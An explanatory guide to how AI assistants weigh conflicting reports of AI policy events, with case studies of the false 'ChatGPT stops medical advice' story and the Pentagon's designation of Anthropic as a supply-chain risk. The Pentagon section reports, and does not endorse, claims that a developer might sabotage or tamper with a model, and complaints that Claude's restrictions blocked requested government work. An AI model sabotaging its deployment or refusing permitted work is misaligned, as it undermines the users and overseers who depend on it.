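# How an AI assistant should handle conflicting reports about recent AI policy events

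## What an assistant faces when reports of an AI policy event disagree

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. Many assistants can search the web, so people ask them about recent AI policy events, such as a new law, a government order to an AI company, a contract dispute or a change to a company's terms of use. Accounts of these events often disagree. Within a day of an announcement, an assistant may find the official statement, a news agency's story, a dozen rewrites of that story, a law firm's newsletter and an angry thread by an investor.

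A source conflict exists when two or more of the texts an assistant has found cannot all be true as answers to the user's question. If one page reports that a government has announced a rule and another reports that companies have no new duties, they may both be right, because a government can announce a rule before bringing it into force. An assistant that treats these reports as conflicting will choose one when it should explain the difference. The opposite mistake, blending two accounts that do conflict into one, is probably worse, because the reader never learns that the sources disagreed.

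### How many people get news this way

Only a minority of US adults get news from AI chatbots, but the share is growing. In the newest survey, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 5,166 US adults in late August 2026 (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports from the same survey that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. About 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Many more people see AI-written answers without seeking them out, as 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

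International figures look lower. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from Oxford's Reuters Institute, put weekly use for news at 10% globally, up from 7% in 2025. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reported 9% in a separate survey of six countries, up from 3% in 2024. These figures don't contradict Pew, because "at least sometimes" is a looser test than "weekly" and the countries differ.

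Many people who use chatbots for news want help that depends on how the assistant handles conflicting reports. In the Reuters Institute data, 42% of these users ask follow-up questions, 33% ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable, and about a third use chatbots partly to combine stories from different outlets. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often click through to the original story, so fewer than half of the users regularly see anything except the assistant's wording. Simon reported that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers.

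### How an assistant answers a question about last week

An assistant's text comes from a language model, which learns from a large body of writing that its developer collected up to some date, called the training cutoff. The training data contains little or nothing from after the cutoff. It is also thin on the last stretch before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for months or years. A model may therefore have learned that a legislator introduced a bill but not that a committee removed its main provisions three weeks later. Nothing in the model's output marks such knowledge as outdated, so if a user asks who runs an agency, the model can give last year's name as fluently as this year's.

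In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six commercial chatbots answered questions about recent news. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC stories into multiple-choice questions. All six chatbots had training cutoffs before the test began. The models tested without web search got 51–61% right; with search on, the range was 89–97%. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would have scored 20%. The scores without search were well above that because a model with no access to the news can often work out what probably happened. A reader has no way to tell such a guess from something the model has looked up.

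Retrieval is the step in which an assistant searches for pages and reads them before it answers. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of titles with short extracts. The assistant opens some of those pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then writes an answer, usually with links. Each stage can go wrong. A query containing the word "ban" will favour pages that contain that word, even if nothing was banned. A paywall may hide all but the first paragraph of the best story. Sometimes the assistant reads only the extracts and doesn't open the document that would have resolved the disagreement.

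Search engines also rank pages by how well they seem to match the query, not by how close the writer was to the event. The original document is often a PDF with a title like "Notice 14 of 2026", on a government site that few people link to, while the stories rewritten from it contain the words that users type. So the first page of results typically has at most one original, several stories based on the same news agency report, and a lot of commentary.

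Counting pages is a poor way to weigh a claim. Reports are independent when their writers learned of the claim separately, so that an error in one would not cause the same error in the others. Ten articles that repeat one reporter's account of one phone call amount to one report. Two articles are stronger evidence than those ten if one writer has read the order and the other has talked to the company that received it. A link at the end of a sentence proves only that the assistant found a page. A user has to open the page to check whether it states the claim, which is known as citation support.

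Machine-written news makes it harder to trace where a claim came from. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that about 9% of newly published articles were written partly or wholly by AI, mostly at small local outlets, and that readers were seldom told. An assistant may therefore be summarising another model's summary. The same researchers found that different chatbots, asked about the same events and with the same web to search, drew on markedly different sources. Two people who ask two assistants the same question can get different accounts, and neither sees what the other's assistant left out.

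For certain queries about breaking news, Google shows a row of original news stories instead of an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, according to the Reuters Institute. Background questions on the same subject still bring up a summary. Withholding a summary is harder for a conversational assistant, since its user has asked it for an answer.

### The kinds of source, and what each can know

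A primary source is a document or statement from the body that acted, such as a law, an order, a letter, a policy page or a company announcement. That body is in the best position to know what it did, when, and in what words. On other points, the source deserves no special trust. A ministry's press release is good evidence of what the ministry announced but weak evidence that the policy will work. A company's blog post about its dispute with a government establishes the company's position, but on everything else it is an interested party's account. This applies equally when the company built the assistant.

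One of the primary sources may be the operative document, the text that has legal or contractual effect. A minister's speech about an order is a primary source, but the order is the operative document. If the speech promises an exemption that the order lacks, companies still have to comply with the order. Sometimes nobody has published the operative document. An assistant should then tell its user that descriptions of the document can't be checked against it, because otherwise the user may mistake a spokesperson's confident description for the document itself.

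Secondary reports are accounts by people who did not take the action themselves and who rely on documents, interviews or other reports. Their quality depends on which of these they use. For example, to correct a ministry's description of a letter, a reporter needs the letter itself, not just another outlet's story about it. Good secondary reports also include what official documents leave out, such as the other side's objections or earlier arguments among officials. Much of this information comes from anonymous sources, so an outside reader can judge it only by the outlet's record and by whether someone else has independently confirmed it.

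Trade publications each cover one industry or profession for its members. Their writers tend to know procedure, and a reporter who has covered health regulation for ten years is unlikely to confuse a draft rule with a final one. But these writers also depend on the people a rule will affect, both as readers and as sources, which can lead them to overstate the importance of a narrow measure.

Investor commentary covers posts, letters, notes and podcasts by people or firms with money at stake in the subject. An investor may know a great deal about a company's finances and may have talked to its executives recently. But the investor has the same text of a bill as everyone else, and also has a reason to want it read in a particular way. That financial stake is a reason to check the investor's claims against the text, though it doesn't make them false.

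These labels describe how a page relates to a particular claim, so one page can have several. A newspaper report that prints a leaked letter in full is a secondary source that contains a primary one. An investor's post is a primary source for what the investor thinks, and there is no better source if that is what the user wants to know.

### Five ways a report goes wrong

In an invented example, the health ministry of a country called Norland publishes a draft order on 3 March. Companies that sell AI systems to hospitals would have to report serious faults to the ministry within 72 hours. The public may comment until the end of April. On 20 March, after complaints, the ministry extends the deadline for reporting faults to seven days.

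A report can be wrong about a measure's *status*, that is, whether it is rumoured, drafted, proposed, announced, signed, in force, suspended or withdrawn. The headline "Norland now makes AI suppliers report faults within 72 hours" is wrong because the Norland order is a draft, and no company has to report anything yet. This error is easy to make because headlines are short and often drop the word "would". A measure can also be suspended or withdrawn later, so a report that it took effect in June does not show that it is still in effect in September.

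Some reports get the scope of a policy wrong. The headline "Norland to force AI companies to report faults" is too broad, because the draft covers only sales to hospitals and only serious faults. Retellings tend to drop qualifiers, and the broader version spreads further because it is more alarming. Catching the error usually requires reading the definitions in the document, where drafters put the limits.

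Some reports name the wrong actor. For example, the headline "Norland's parliament moves to police hospital AI" is wrong because parliament has done nothing. The ministry wrote the draft and can withdraw it by itself. Reports make the same mistake when they call one state's bill "US law" or treat an employee's post as company policy. This misleads readers about what can happen next and whom to ask.

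Reports can disagree because one of them is outdated. A page might say, "Suppliers will have 72 hours to report a fault," which was true on 3 March but became false on 20 March. An assistant that finds the page in April can't tell from the sentence that the rule has changed. In a real case, Suzgun and colleagues correctly reported from Pew's 2025 survey that about one in ten US adults consult chatbots for news at least sometimes, but the 2026 survey has since superseded that figure. The assistant should compare the date of the fact with the date of the question. A page's timestamp is only a rough guide, since a site may update it after fixing a typo.

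Some reports state an inference as fact. Suppose an analyst notices that Medora, also invented, would bear most of the cost of Norland's order, and writes that the order "may be aimed at" Medora. The next writer drops the "may" and reports, "Norland drafted the order to drive out Medora, its biggest foreign supplier." The inference could still be correct, but nobody has produced evidence for it beyond the analyst's reasoning, and five more articles repeating it would add none.

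An assistant can make all of these errors on its own, because condensing several pages into a paragraph means dropping qualifiers and dates. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, journalists found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in a fifth of the answers they assessed.

### Three questions about one event

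An assistant can clear up much of the confusion by separating what an organization said or signed, what effect that has, and why the organization acted. People tend to ask about all three at once. Someone who asks "Is Norland cracking down on AI?" is asking about a document, its consequences and the ministry's intentions, and the evidence for each is different.

The text is enough to establish what the ministry said or signed. If the text is public, an assistant can answer without hedging and give the date and the wording.

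The effect of a policy event is harder to establish. An assistant should start with the operative document, but its legal force may depend on a start date, an older law or a court that has suspended it. Practical effects can also come before legal ones. Norland's hospitals might write the 72-hour deadline into their contracts in March because of a draft that binds nobody, and a supplier who then complained of a new burden would be telling the truth. The assistant's answer should then say both that the order has no legal force and that suppliers are already changing what they do.

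Motive is the hardest of the three questions to settle. The ministry may say it acted for patient safety, but evidence of whether safety motivated the officials, such as internal messages, testimony under oath or suspicious timing, tends to come late or never. An assistant can report the stated reason as the ministry's and a critic's theory as the critic's. Its confidence should differ from one question to the next and be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often its statements turn out true.

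Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Norland cracks down on hospital AI", the ministry insists that its draft imposes no obligations, and an investor in Medora calls the draft protectionist. The headline loosely describes the document. The ministry is right that the draft isn't binding, at least until it signs an order. The investor is making a claim about motive, which contradicts the ministry's stated concern for patients only if that concern was a pretext. An assistant cannot tell from the published record whether it was.

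## The false report that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice

In early November 2025, news sites in several countries falsely reported that ChatGPT would no longer give medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had changed the wording of its usage policies, which list what people may not do with its products, but the chatbot kept answering the same questions. This case should have been easier to settle than most, because the policies were public throughout and anyone could test the chatbot by asking it a medical question.

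### How the report spread

OpenAI published the new policy weeks before it took effect. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October already shows the effective date of 29 October and the clause that later led to the false report. The clause forbids people to use OpenAI's services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to the page's change log, OpenAI updated the policy to "reflect a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services".

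On 1 November the Belarusian news outlet NEXTA posted on X that ChatGPT had stopped advising people about their health, legal problems and finances. It said the chatbot was now an "educational tool", no longer a consultant, and that this was explicit in the new terms. According to NE Herald, which quoted the post at length, NEXTA also said ChatGPT no longer gave names or doses of medicines, templates for lawsuits, or investment tips.

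The betting platform Kalshi made a similar claim in a post it has since deleted. In May 2025, Kalshi had announced a partnership with Elon Musk's company xAI and withdrawn the announcement within hours because the details "had not been mutually confirmed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Pulls Announcement on xAI Deal Hours After Touting It* (2025). One earlier retraction is limited evidence that Kalshi is unreliable, but it was a reason to look for the document before repeating the post.

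By 3 November the story was on many news sites. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* credited NEXTA in the text but not in the headline. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote that OpenAI "has announced a major update", presenting an outsider's reading of the terms as a statement by the company. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, search consultant David McSweeney checked the claim that day and found that xAI's chatbot Grok confirmed it at first and changed its answer only when shown the details.

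Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, called the story "not true" on X the same day. He wrote that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model behaved as it had before. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reprinted the post in full.

The claim kept circulating after the denial. That evening, Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, wrote in the legal news service Law360 that individuals couldn't use OpenAI's products to provide "any legal or medical advice", leaving out both of the clause's limits. Two days later, the forum member usonian (2025), in *OpenAI ends legal and medical advice on ChatGPT*, shared a CTV News story from that morning that still reported the change as real. On 18 December, the law firm KJK (2025) was still describing a "ban".

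### What had changed in the terms

OpenAI had rules on professional advice before the false report. A copy of its *Usage policies* (2023) from that February bars tailored legal or financial advice unless a qualified person reviews it. It also flatly prohibits telling people that they have, or don't have, a certain health condition, which is stricter than anything OpenAI later wrote on health. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, reproduces the next wording in a footnote.

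| Policy text | What users may not do | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Offer tailored legal or financial advice; tell people whether they have a health condition or how to treat it | A qualified person reviews the legal or financial advice; no exception for health |
| As quoted in December 2024 | Provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice | A qualified professional reviews it, and the user discloses the use of AI and its limits |
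| October 2025 | Provide tailored advice that requires a licence, with law and medicine as examples | A licensed professional is appropriately involved |
| November 2026 | Build or offer AI tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence | A licensed professional is appropriately involved |

Between December 2024 and October 2025, "review" by a professional became "involvement", and the clause lost both the duty to disclose the use of AI and the word "financial". None of these edits looks like a crackdown. NEXTA's claim about financial advice has particularly little support in the new clause, which doesn't mention money.

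The licence phrase is harder to date. PPC Land, relying on McSweeney's screenshots, called the March 2025 wording "identical" to the new text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* also said earlier versions contained the phrase, but added that older policies had similar rules without it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) described the October update as a change in wording. These accounts can't all be exactly right. An assistant could safely have told a user that the rule was old and that OpenAI had reworded it sometime since December 2024.

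The October 2025 update may also have changed whom the rule covered. Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024) records that in January 2024 OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists, one for everyone, one for developers and one for people who build custom chatbots. The update merged them. If a clause had appeared only in the list for developers or the list for chatbot builders, the merger would have extended it to everyone without changing its wording, so a careful comparison needs to include the old headings as well as the text under them.

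Reading the original clause didn't always prevent the mistake. The forum post *ChatGPT’s usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice* quoted the clause in full and still drew the conclusion in its title. The clause begins with what "you" may not do, so it restricts the user rather than the chatbot. It is also conditional, like a rule against selling certain medicines without a prescription, which still allows sales with one. Tom's Guide took the clause to mean that people shouldn't use ChatGPT's advice on somebody else without consulting a professional, and McSweeney read it in much the same way. The October 2025 text doesn't include the word "others", so this was an interpretation, though a sensible one.

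### What the denial was worth

Singhal's post answered two claims. The first was that OpenAI had changed its terms, and the documents show that he was right about the substance of the rule but imprecise about its wording. The second was that ChatGPT now behaved differently, which no policy page could confirm or refute.

OpenAI knew better than anyone whether it had altered the model, but it also had a commercial reason to deny the story. According to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026), more than 40 million people were using ChatGPT for health information every day by January. AJMC (2026) reported that the company launched ChatGPT Health for consumers that month and a product for hospitals a day later. The denial was still fairly good evidence, mainly because a false one would have been easy to expose.

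People who tried the chatbot mostly confirmed what he said. When a columnist at the health technology site HIStalk gave it an invented patient and told it to act as a junior doctor, it listed assessments and interventions to perform. Bloomberg Government reported that the chatbot would still draft a contract. PPC Land found that some Reddit users described refusals while others got normal answers. Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a few refusals would probably have occurred in any week.

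The lawyers focused on who pays when the advice is bad. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel also called the change a shift in liability, but doubted anyone knew whether it would hold up in court. He thought OpenAI might be able to countersue for breach of the terms if a user accused it of malpractice. Another firm, Baker Donelson, told clients that the tools would work as before and that the revisions "essentially attempt to limit liability".

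This reading is plausible and partly agrees with NEXTA's post, which blamed fear of lawsuits, but it is still an inference about motive. OpenAI didn't respond when Bloomberg Government asked about its intent. A similar rule had existed since 2023, so the wish to limit liability can't by itself explain why the company reworded the rule in 2025.

### Tracing the claim to its source

An assistant that finds ten pages making the same claim should first check which source each page credits. IBTimes UK and NE Herald both credit NEXTA, so they count as one report. McSweeney similarly described the wider coverage as "one report that just kept getting parroted by all the other outlets".

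When a page doesn't credit a useful source, unusual wording can help trace where its claim came from. BusinessDay presented the news as OpenAI's own announcement, writing that the company was reclassifying its model as "an educational tool rather than a consultant". The phrase "educational tool" does not occur in OpenAI's policy, and BusinessDay and NEXTA are unlikely to have invented the same contrast independently. BusinessDay was almost certainly repeating NEXTA, directly or through another site.

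NEXTA's post of 1 November came before the wave of articles on 3 November. Kalshi's post has been deleted, so an assistant can't check its page for the date. It should therefore call NEXTA's post the earliest dated version, but not the origin.

The last step is to check what the earliest report was based on. NEXTA cited the new terms, not a leak or an interview. Anyone could open those terms, and they contain neither the "educational tool" label nor a list of forbidden answers. The assistant can then use the change log, the link to the previous version and archived copies to see how much of the clause was new.

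Corrections need checking too. PPC Land got the main point right but dated NEXTA's post to 3 November. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* rated the rumour misleading, but quoted OpenAI's page as stating that ChatGPT "must not be used to provide medical, legal, or financial advice", a sentence that isn't in the October policy. It also said that the chatbot can't recommend medicines or doses and is an educational resource, "not a consultative one", which closely resembles the NEXTA post it was debunking. KJK's list of banned uses likewise includes recommending medications or dosages, which the policy doesn't mention.

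### Why nine copies add nothing

A little arithmetic shows how much damage double counting does. All the numbers here are illustrative.

The odds of a claim compare the chance that it is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

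Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 1 to 4 that ChatGPT has stopped giving medical and legal advice. It then finds NEXTA's post and gives the post a likelihood ratio of 3, since outlets report true changes more often than they invent false ones. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

The assistant then finds nine articles that repeat the post. Their writers checked nothing, so they would have published the same articles whether or not the claim was true. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 4. An assistant that mistakes the copies for independent reports multiplies the odds by 3 nine more times, a factor of 19,683.

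The change log doesn't mention a ban on medical and legal advice, which is evidence against the report, because OpenAI would probably have listed one. If there was a one in four chance that OpenAI would leave a real ban out of the log, and it was certain not to list a ban that didn't exist, the likelihood ratio for a ban versus no ban is 1/4.

| Evidence | Odds if copies count for nothing | Odds if copies count as independent |
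|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| NEXTA's post | 3 to 4 (43%) | 3 to 4 (43%) |
| Nine copies | 3 to 4 (43%) | 59,049 to 4 (99.99%) |
| Change log | 3 to 16 (16%) | 59,049 to 16 (99.97%) |

An assistant that counts the copies properly will find the claim less likely after reading the change log than it did at the start. If it counts the copies as independent reports, it can remain almost certain of the false claim even after reading the log. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models actually give repeated claims extra weight.

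An article that repeats a story can also add evidence. If a reporter tried a few medical questions before repeating this one, the ratio for that article should reflect the test. Evidence against a claim can overlap too. OpenAI wrote the change log and employed Singhal, so his denial should count for less than an outsider's. If its ratio would have been 1/4 alone, it might be 1/2 after the log, which gives odds of 3 to 32, or a probability of about 9%. The HIStalk test came from outside the company, so it would move the odds further than a second OpenAI spokesperson could.

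The ratio of 1/4 for the log isn't very strong, and later events support that caution. OpenAI narrowed the advice clause in November 2026, but its own summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), didn't list the change, unless OpenAI meant the phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" to cover it.

### What an assistant should have answered

On 2 November there was no denial yet, but the policy, its change log and older versions were all available. A good answer to "Has ChatGPT stopped giving medical advice?" would have been:

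> ChatGPT probably hasn't stopped giving medical and legal advice. The claim seems to come from a NEXTA post of 1 November about OpenAI's usage policies. The policies bar users from providing tailored advice that needs a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI has had similar rules since 2023, and they don't say that ChatGPT will refuse medical questions. I haven't found a statement from OpenAI about whether the chatbot itself has changed.

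By 4 November the answer could be firmer on behaviour, while keeping the wording separate:

> No. OpenAI's head of health AI said on 3 November that the model's behaviour has not changed. That is the company's own account, but you can check it by asking ChatGPT a medical or legal question. The story probably started because OpenAI reworded its rule on professional advice. The rule limits what users may do with the service, and an older version was already in place.

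From mid-November the assistant could have added that several lawyers saw the wording as an attempt to move liability to users, and that OpenAI had not explained the wording's purpose. An answer given in December 2026 should describe the terms differently, because OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, restrict "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. The clause no longer applies to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

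## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In the ChatGPT case, one public policy page was enough to establish the rule. But official documents can contradict one another, and an assistant then has to work out which are legally binding. Within about a week in early 2026, the US government produced two social media posts, two letters and a memorandum about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They differed on who had to stop using Claude, for what work, and how soon.

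The dispute began over contract terms. The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, though the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

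On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military technology, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

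### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". In the same post, he gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic "a Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". He went much further than Trump, writing that, "effective immediately", no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said Anthropic itself would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and he called the decision final.

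Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that sells seats to the army from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. In the same post, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had not yet done, and declared a ban on contractors that was supposedly already in force.

Neither post named a law, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to clients of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher on 2 March in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. They noted that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to rely on a statute, section 3252, and that the ban on all commercial activity appeared to go beyond what it allows. They still advised contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude, because the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally. The legal site Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t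 Mean* took the same view of the statute and added that nothing suggested the Pentagon had carried out the designation yet.

These two analyses differed on whether the government had used section 3252 before. Mortlock and colleagues, at a law firm, wrote that the government had used it against Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei, while Just Security found no public record of its use against any company. The law firm had probably confused section 3252 with other legal measures, since Congress itself had banned federal agencies from using Kaspersky's software. But the Pentagon doesn't have to disclose such designations, so an assistant could safely say only that there was no public record of earlier use.

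### The letters and the statutes behind them

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, both dated the day before, each declaring it a supply-chain risk. One invoked 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to another law firm's account, Wiley Rein's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Someone who had heard about "the letter" could easily have missed that there were two. Differences between the statutes later decided the court cases, as the California order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) show.

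| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the sabotage | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Technology covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Information technology more generally, including software and services |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems | Exclude a supplier from the department's contracts and subcontracts |
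| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which the Pentagon may delay in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Neither statute authorizes the government to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. Just Security noted that Section 3252 also excludes the Pentagon's own routine administrative systems, such as payroll, so the military's personnel office could in principle have kept using Claude under that statute.

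The section 4713 letter was broader. It covered all of Anthropic's products that fall under the statute and invoked every procurement power the statute offers, "effective immediately". The letter was still much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) interprets the letter as excluding the company from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. The brief treats the ban on all commercial activity as separate, a "secondary boycott" that Hegseth ordered in his post.

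Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to prefer a narrow reading of the letter, since more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about working with the company. But the government's lawyers read the letter in much the same way. In a filing of 19 March, which the brief quotes, they wrote that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts". They also had a reason to prefer a narrow reading, since a narrow ban is easier to defend in court. The wording of the statute supports this reading too, and it is better evidence than the statements of either side.

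The same lawyers described the section 3252 letter as narrower still. According to Wiley Rein, they told the California court that it would not prevent a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military national security system. The other letter would have barred that work, so an assistant that had found only the California hearing would have told a programmer to go ahead with work that was prohibited.

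After the letters, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memorandum ordering the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. The California order dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Anthropic dates it to 6 March. The discrepancy hardly matters to a contractor, because the 180 days end on either 1 or 2 September.

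### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth argued publicly that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. The formal case is in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Northern District of California quotes Michael as calling AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

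Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operational decisions, questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, and dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The litigation undermined the claim about interference in mid-operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. Its lawyers then told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They argued that the Pentagon was worried that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

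That argument is harder to dismiss. A developer shapes a model's behaviour during training, and the buyer can't detect every tendency that results. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it, and that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract instead of arguing in public. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only ground specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

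The two courts later described the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Northern District of California found that, in a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for government. The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to the California court, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor a question, nobody had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. An assistant that summarised only one of these opinions would give a one-sided account that carried a court's authority.

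### What each court decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that day that the law behind section 4713 requires challenges to be filed in the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the posts and the section 3252 letter in a separate suit in the federal district court in San Francisco.

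On 26 March the San Francisco court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing either post or the section 3252 designation. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products on 3 April.

On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes the ruling accurately in its title, because a "stay" would have suspended the designation. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, hailed "today's D.C. Circuit stay allowing the government to designate Anthropic" in a post carried by the radio station WFMD. He was right that the government had won that round, but the court had denied a stay.

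On 27 August the San Francisco court issued its full judgment, mostly in Anthropic's favor. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. It also ruled that the section 3252 designation went beyond the statute, which Congress aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, and Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. Anthropic lost one constitutional claim, that Trump had no authority at all to direct agencies to stop using its technology.

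On 25 September the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk that the statute covers. The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

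CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic's request for a stay, so its criticism is unsurprising, but it does know its members' concerns.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Constantin (2026) covered the request the next day in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) reported that the request was still open on 20 November and predicted that the court would grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

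### How opposite headlines could both be right

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) appeared on 28 August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) followed four weeks later. The two courts had ruled on different letters, so the appeals court had not overturned the judge, although someone who saw the headlines in that order would naturally conclude that it had. Appeals from the judge's court in San Francisco go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

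Anyone who read past the headlines could find the explanation. Axios mentioned the other designation under "What's next", where an assistant that reads only search extracts could miss it. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), from the little-known site Press Rundown, gave one of the clearest accounts, explaining that Anthropic had gone to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations.

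Reporters had faced the same problem in April. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) said the Washington ruling "appears to conflict" with the California order. The same evening, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) distinguished the designation, which stayed in force, from the wider government ban, which remained blocked. The trade publication MeriTalk concluded that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

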